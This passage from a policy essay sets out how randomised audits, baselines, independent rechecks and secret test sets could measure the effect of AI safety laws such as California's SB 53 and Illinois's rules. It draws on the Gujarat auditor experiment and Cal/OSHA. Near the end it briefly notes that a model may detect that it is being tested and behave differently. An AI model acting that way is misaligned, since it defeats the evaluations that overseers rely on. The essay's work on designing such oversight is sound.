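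The researchers didn't have the full list of workplaces from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they couldn't identify those that had lost the lottery and had to find similar ones themselves. A US Department of Labor review therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate", although injuries at the inspected and comparison workplaces had followed similar trends before the inspections. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by saving the full list before the draw and recording every audit planned but not carried out.

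Random inspections can measure the effect of being inspected, but not the full effect of the law. Suppose developers would keep 50 percent of their safety promises without a law. The threat of inspection raises this to 70 percent for all developers, and an actual inspection raises it to 80 percent. Comparing inspected and uninspected developers would show an effect of 10 percentage points, although the law's full effect on the inspected ones is 30. Levine acknowledges that his team's method also misses how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

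A regulator could measure part of this deterrent effect by randomly varying the threat of an audit. It might announce that some parts of a company's safety framework, chosen at random, have a 10 percent chance of being audited and the others a 50 percent chance. If the company kept its promises better in the second group before any audit began, the threat alone would have improved compliance.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

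Audits are useful as evidence only if auditors report what they find. Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR telling California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

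In the Indian state of Gujarat, letting polluting factories hire their own auditors had corrupted the audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, about half of which stayed in the old system. Those plants often paid less than a proper audit cost, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

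For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

In the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to do so. The same auditor reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects, though Duflo and her colleagues found nonexperimental evidence that paying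 auditors for accuracy helped.

More honest audits can also make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose developers break 30 percent of their safety promises, but auditors report only one in five violations, so the official rate is 6 percent. A reform then makes auditors honest, and developers respond by cutting violations to 20 percent. If auditors now report nine out of ten violations, the official rate triples to 18 percent, even though actual violations have fallen by a third. To detect the improvement, a regulator needs independent checks of the same promises before and after the reform.

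### What to randomise when there are six developers

Cal/OSHA had hundreds of workplaces to choose from, but SB 53 covers fewer than ten developers. A regulator can still randomise within each company, for example by auditing a random selection of a developer's models, safeguards or framework sections and leaving the rest for later. Each developer then serves as its own comparison group, so differences between companies such as Meta and Anthropic don't distort the result.

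The table shows how many different draws are possible with six developers. That number limits how convincing a permutation test can be.

| What the lottery decides | Possible draws | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which three developers have their audit first | 20 | 5% |
| Which of two safeguards at each developer has its audit first | 64 | 1.6% |
| Which five of ten framework sections at each developer have their audit first | About 256 trillion | Practically zero |

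In the second row, the two safeguards might be a filter against hacking requests and a filter against questions about biological weapons. The lottery has two possible results at each company, so six companies give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If the audited safeguard improved more than the other at all six, the chance of that result from luck alone would be 1 in 64. The design would also work with five companies, where the chance is 1 in 32, but not with four, where it is 1 in 16.

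For the third row, SB 53 already provides a list, because it requires a framework to cover ten topics. With one section per topic, six developers would have 60 sections in total. Auditors could examine 30 of them in the first half of the year. Another team could then check all 60 without knowing which ones had been audited.

Suppose this team finds that developers follow 24 of the 30 audited sections (80 percent) and 18 of the 30 unaudited ones (60 percent). The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +43, so even this design would leave considerable doubt about a large effect. A true effect of 30 points, from 60 to 90 percent, would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level about four times in five. Repeating the lottery each year would help, but sections audited one year may still be better the next, which would make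 them a poor comparison group.

Spillover can hide part of the effect here too, because a company that learns from an audit of its hacking tests may also improve its tests for biological risks. If half of the improvement spreads to the unaudited sections, an effect of 20 points will look like 10. A lottery therefore works better for narrow safeguards run by separate teams than for models that share training or sections that the same manager oversees.

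A sample too small to show how much safer audits made AI can still expose dishonest audits. Suppose a regulator randomly re-examines two of the ten sections at each of six developers, the same 20 percent as in Gujarat. If auditors had wrongly approved 29 percent of sections, the chance that all 12 checks would find nothing wrong is 0.71¹², or less than 2 percent.

### Cheaper preparations

Most laws will probably begin without a lottery, but legislators can still make them easier to evaluate by paying for a baseline, a measurement of the indicators taken before companies have reason to respond. Ideally, the same people would ask the same questions before and after the law takes effect. Taking a baseline can itself change behaviour, as when companies published more because the Transparency Index's researchers had asked them for reports, so it should rely where possible on existing records,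 such as old test logs, or on checks of a random sample of each company's work.

Regulators should also set and publish their indicators in advance, along with the date and direction of the change they expect. If they revise an indicator later, they can calculate both versions for a few years and publish both with little extra work. Suppose three incidents meet California's definition in one year. The state then widens the definition, and 20 incidents qualify the next year, only two of which would have met the old one. The reported count rises from 3 to 20, even though the count under the old definition fell from 3 to 2.

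Keeping better records of safety frameworks would be almost as easy. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list the changes or archive old versions. Legislators could require companies to keep every version online with its date and every change marked, as Anthropic has already done for some revisions. Zhu's silent revision rate would then be zero by law, so it would no longer be a useful indicator. Researchers could instead study whether revisions weaken or strengthen a company's promises, without relying on outsiders to have saved the old versions.

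A public body could also keep a fixed set of secret tests and run them on each new model, so that after a law takes effect, developers can't choose tests that make their models look better.

### Rules that are still taking shape

Illinois has the most convenient timetable for a baseline because its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028. The state or a foundation could pay for trial audits in 2027, using the same questions that the official auditors will use in 2028. Companies have known about these duties since July 2026 and may already be preparing, so a comparison with this baseline would probably understate the law's effect, but it would still be far better than having no baseline.

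All large developers in Illinois will need a yearly audit, so the state can't choose at random which developers are audited. It could instead have a second team recheck randomly chosen parts of each audit without warning. This might require new legal powers, and developers would still choose their main auditors.

California could go further. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside the labs, having them check safety frameworks, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations published on 18 November include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI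 that designs its own successors.

Lost Coast Outpost reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation. If California does this, it should assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. Researchers could then see whether some auditors consistently find more problems than others, because no auditor would get only the easy companies. Auditors' independence will be hard to guarantee in such a small field. One person who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53 now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another works at Anthropic.

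Several of the proposals would change existing indicators. The panel wants developers to report more kinds of incident and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Early reports are more likely to contain mistakes, so the state should count confirmed incidents separately from first reports. Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees would probably also raise the number of complaints, simply because more people could safely make them.

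Another proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Researchers could then better judge whether a sudden change in a safety score came from a law or from faster research. The shutdown duty would also be unusually easy to measure, because a regulator could call unannounced drills on random dates and record how long each company takes to switch off a model. The regulator could start with voluntary drills before the duty applies.

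Timing matters more than any of these details. If California introduces new standards, audits and reporting rules on the same day, nobody will be able to separate their effects. A Californian law usually takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A law passed in 2027 would then apply from January 2028, and legislators could start its parts a few months apart. They can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, so a baseline collected now would predate the bills, though not the recommendations.

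California's existing audit law is less promising. Moses explains that SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates state-approved verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. An audit can count in a company's favour if someone later sues it over harm from AI, so careful companies may be the most likely to volunteer. Levine warned Congress about a similar problem with a voluntary workplace safety programme. Its members had few injuries, but companies needed a below-average injury rate to join and to stay, so even a useless programme would have looked successful. If more companies want an audit than the approved verifiers can handle, a lottery among the applicants would solve this selection problem.

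A federal law that replaced state rules might end the states' incident counts and audits just as the records became long enough to be useful. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes one such proposal, the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would create a national system of licensed verifiers and reports to a federal agency. Congress could prevent this interruption by requiring the federal agency to continue the states' indicators for several years. Randomizing the order of developers' first audits would be especially valuable under a national law, because such a law would reach every American developer at once.

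### The case against waiting and watching

Delaying protection for the sake of research can lead to deaths. Suppose a full set of audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 percent a year. Delaying half of the audits by six months would lose a quarter of the first year's benefit, or 0.25 percentage points. This 1 in 400 chance of a catastrophe that the audits would have prevented is a large risk to take for a better estimate.

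Choosing the order of audits by lottery has a much smaller drawback if some audits have to wait anyway. California has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for approving verifiers, and few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer. When there aren't enough auditors, a lottery doesn't add to the overall delay. It can still delay the most urgent audits, so the regulator should examine the most dangerous models and safeguards first and draw lots only among the rest. The results would then apply only to the less urgent cases.

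Developers may also prepare for any test they know about. A company that knows which framework section will be checked next may neglect the others, and a developer that has seen the test questions can train a model to answer them. The Gujarat regulator announced that the chance of a recheck was 20 percent, but not when or where rechecks would happen. An AI regulator could do the same with audits. It could also keep its test questions secret but publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a question. Secrecy doesn't help when a model can detect that it is being tested, so the regulator should compare the test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

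Confidentiality is a serious obstacle, because test logs and security plans could help thieves and competitors. Levine recommended that regulators share more data with independent evaluators under suitable protection. Researchers could submit their calculations to a regulator, which would run them on its own computers and release only the results. Randomised audits suit this arrangement well. In the example of 60 sections, the main result is two numbers, 80 and 60 percent, which wouldn't reveal which company broke which promise.
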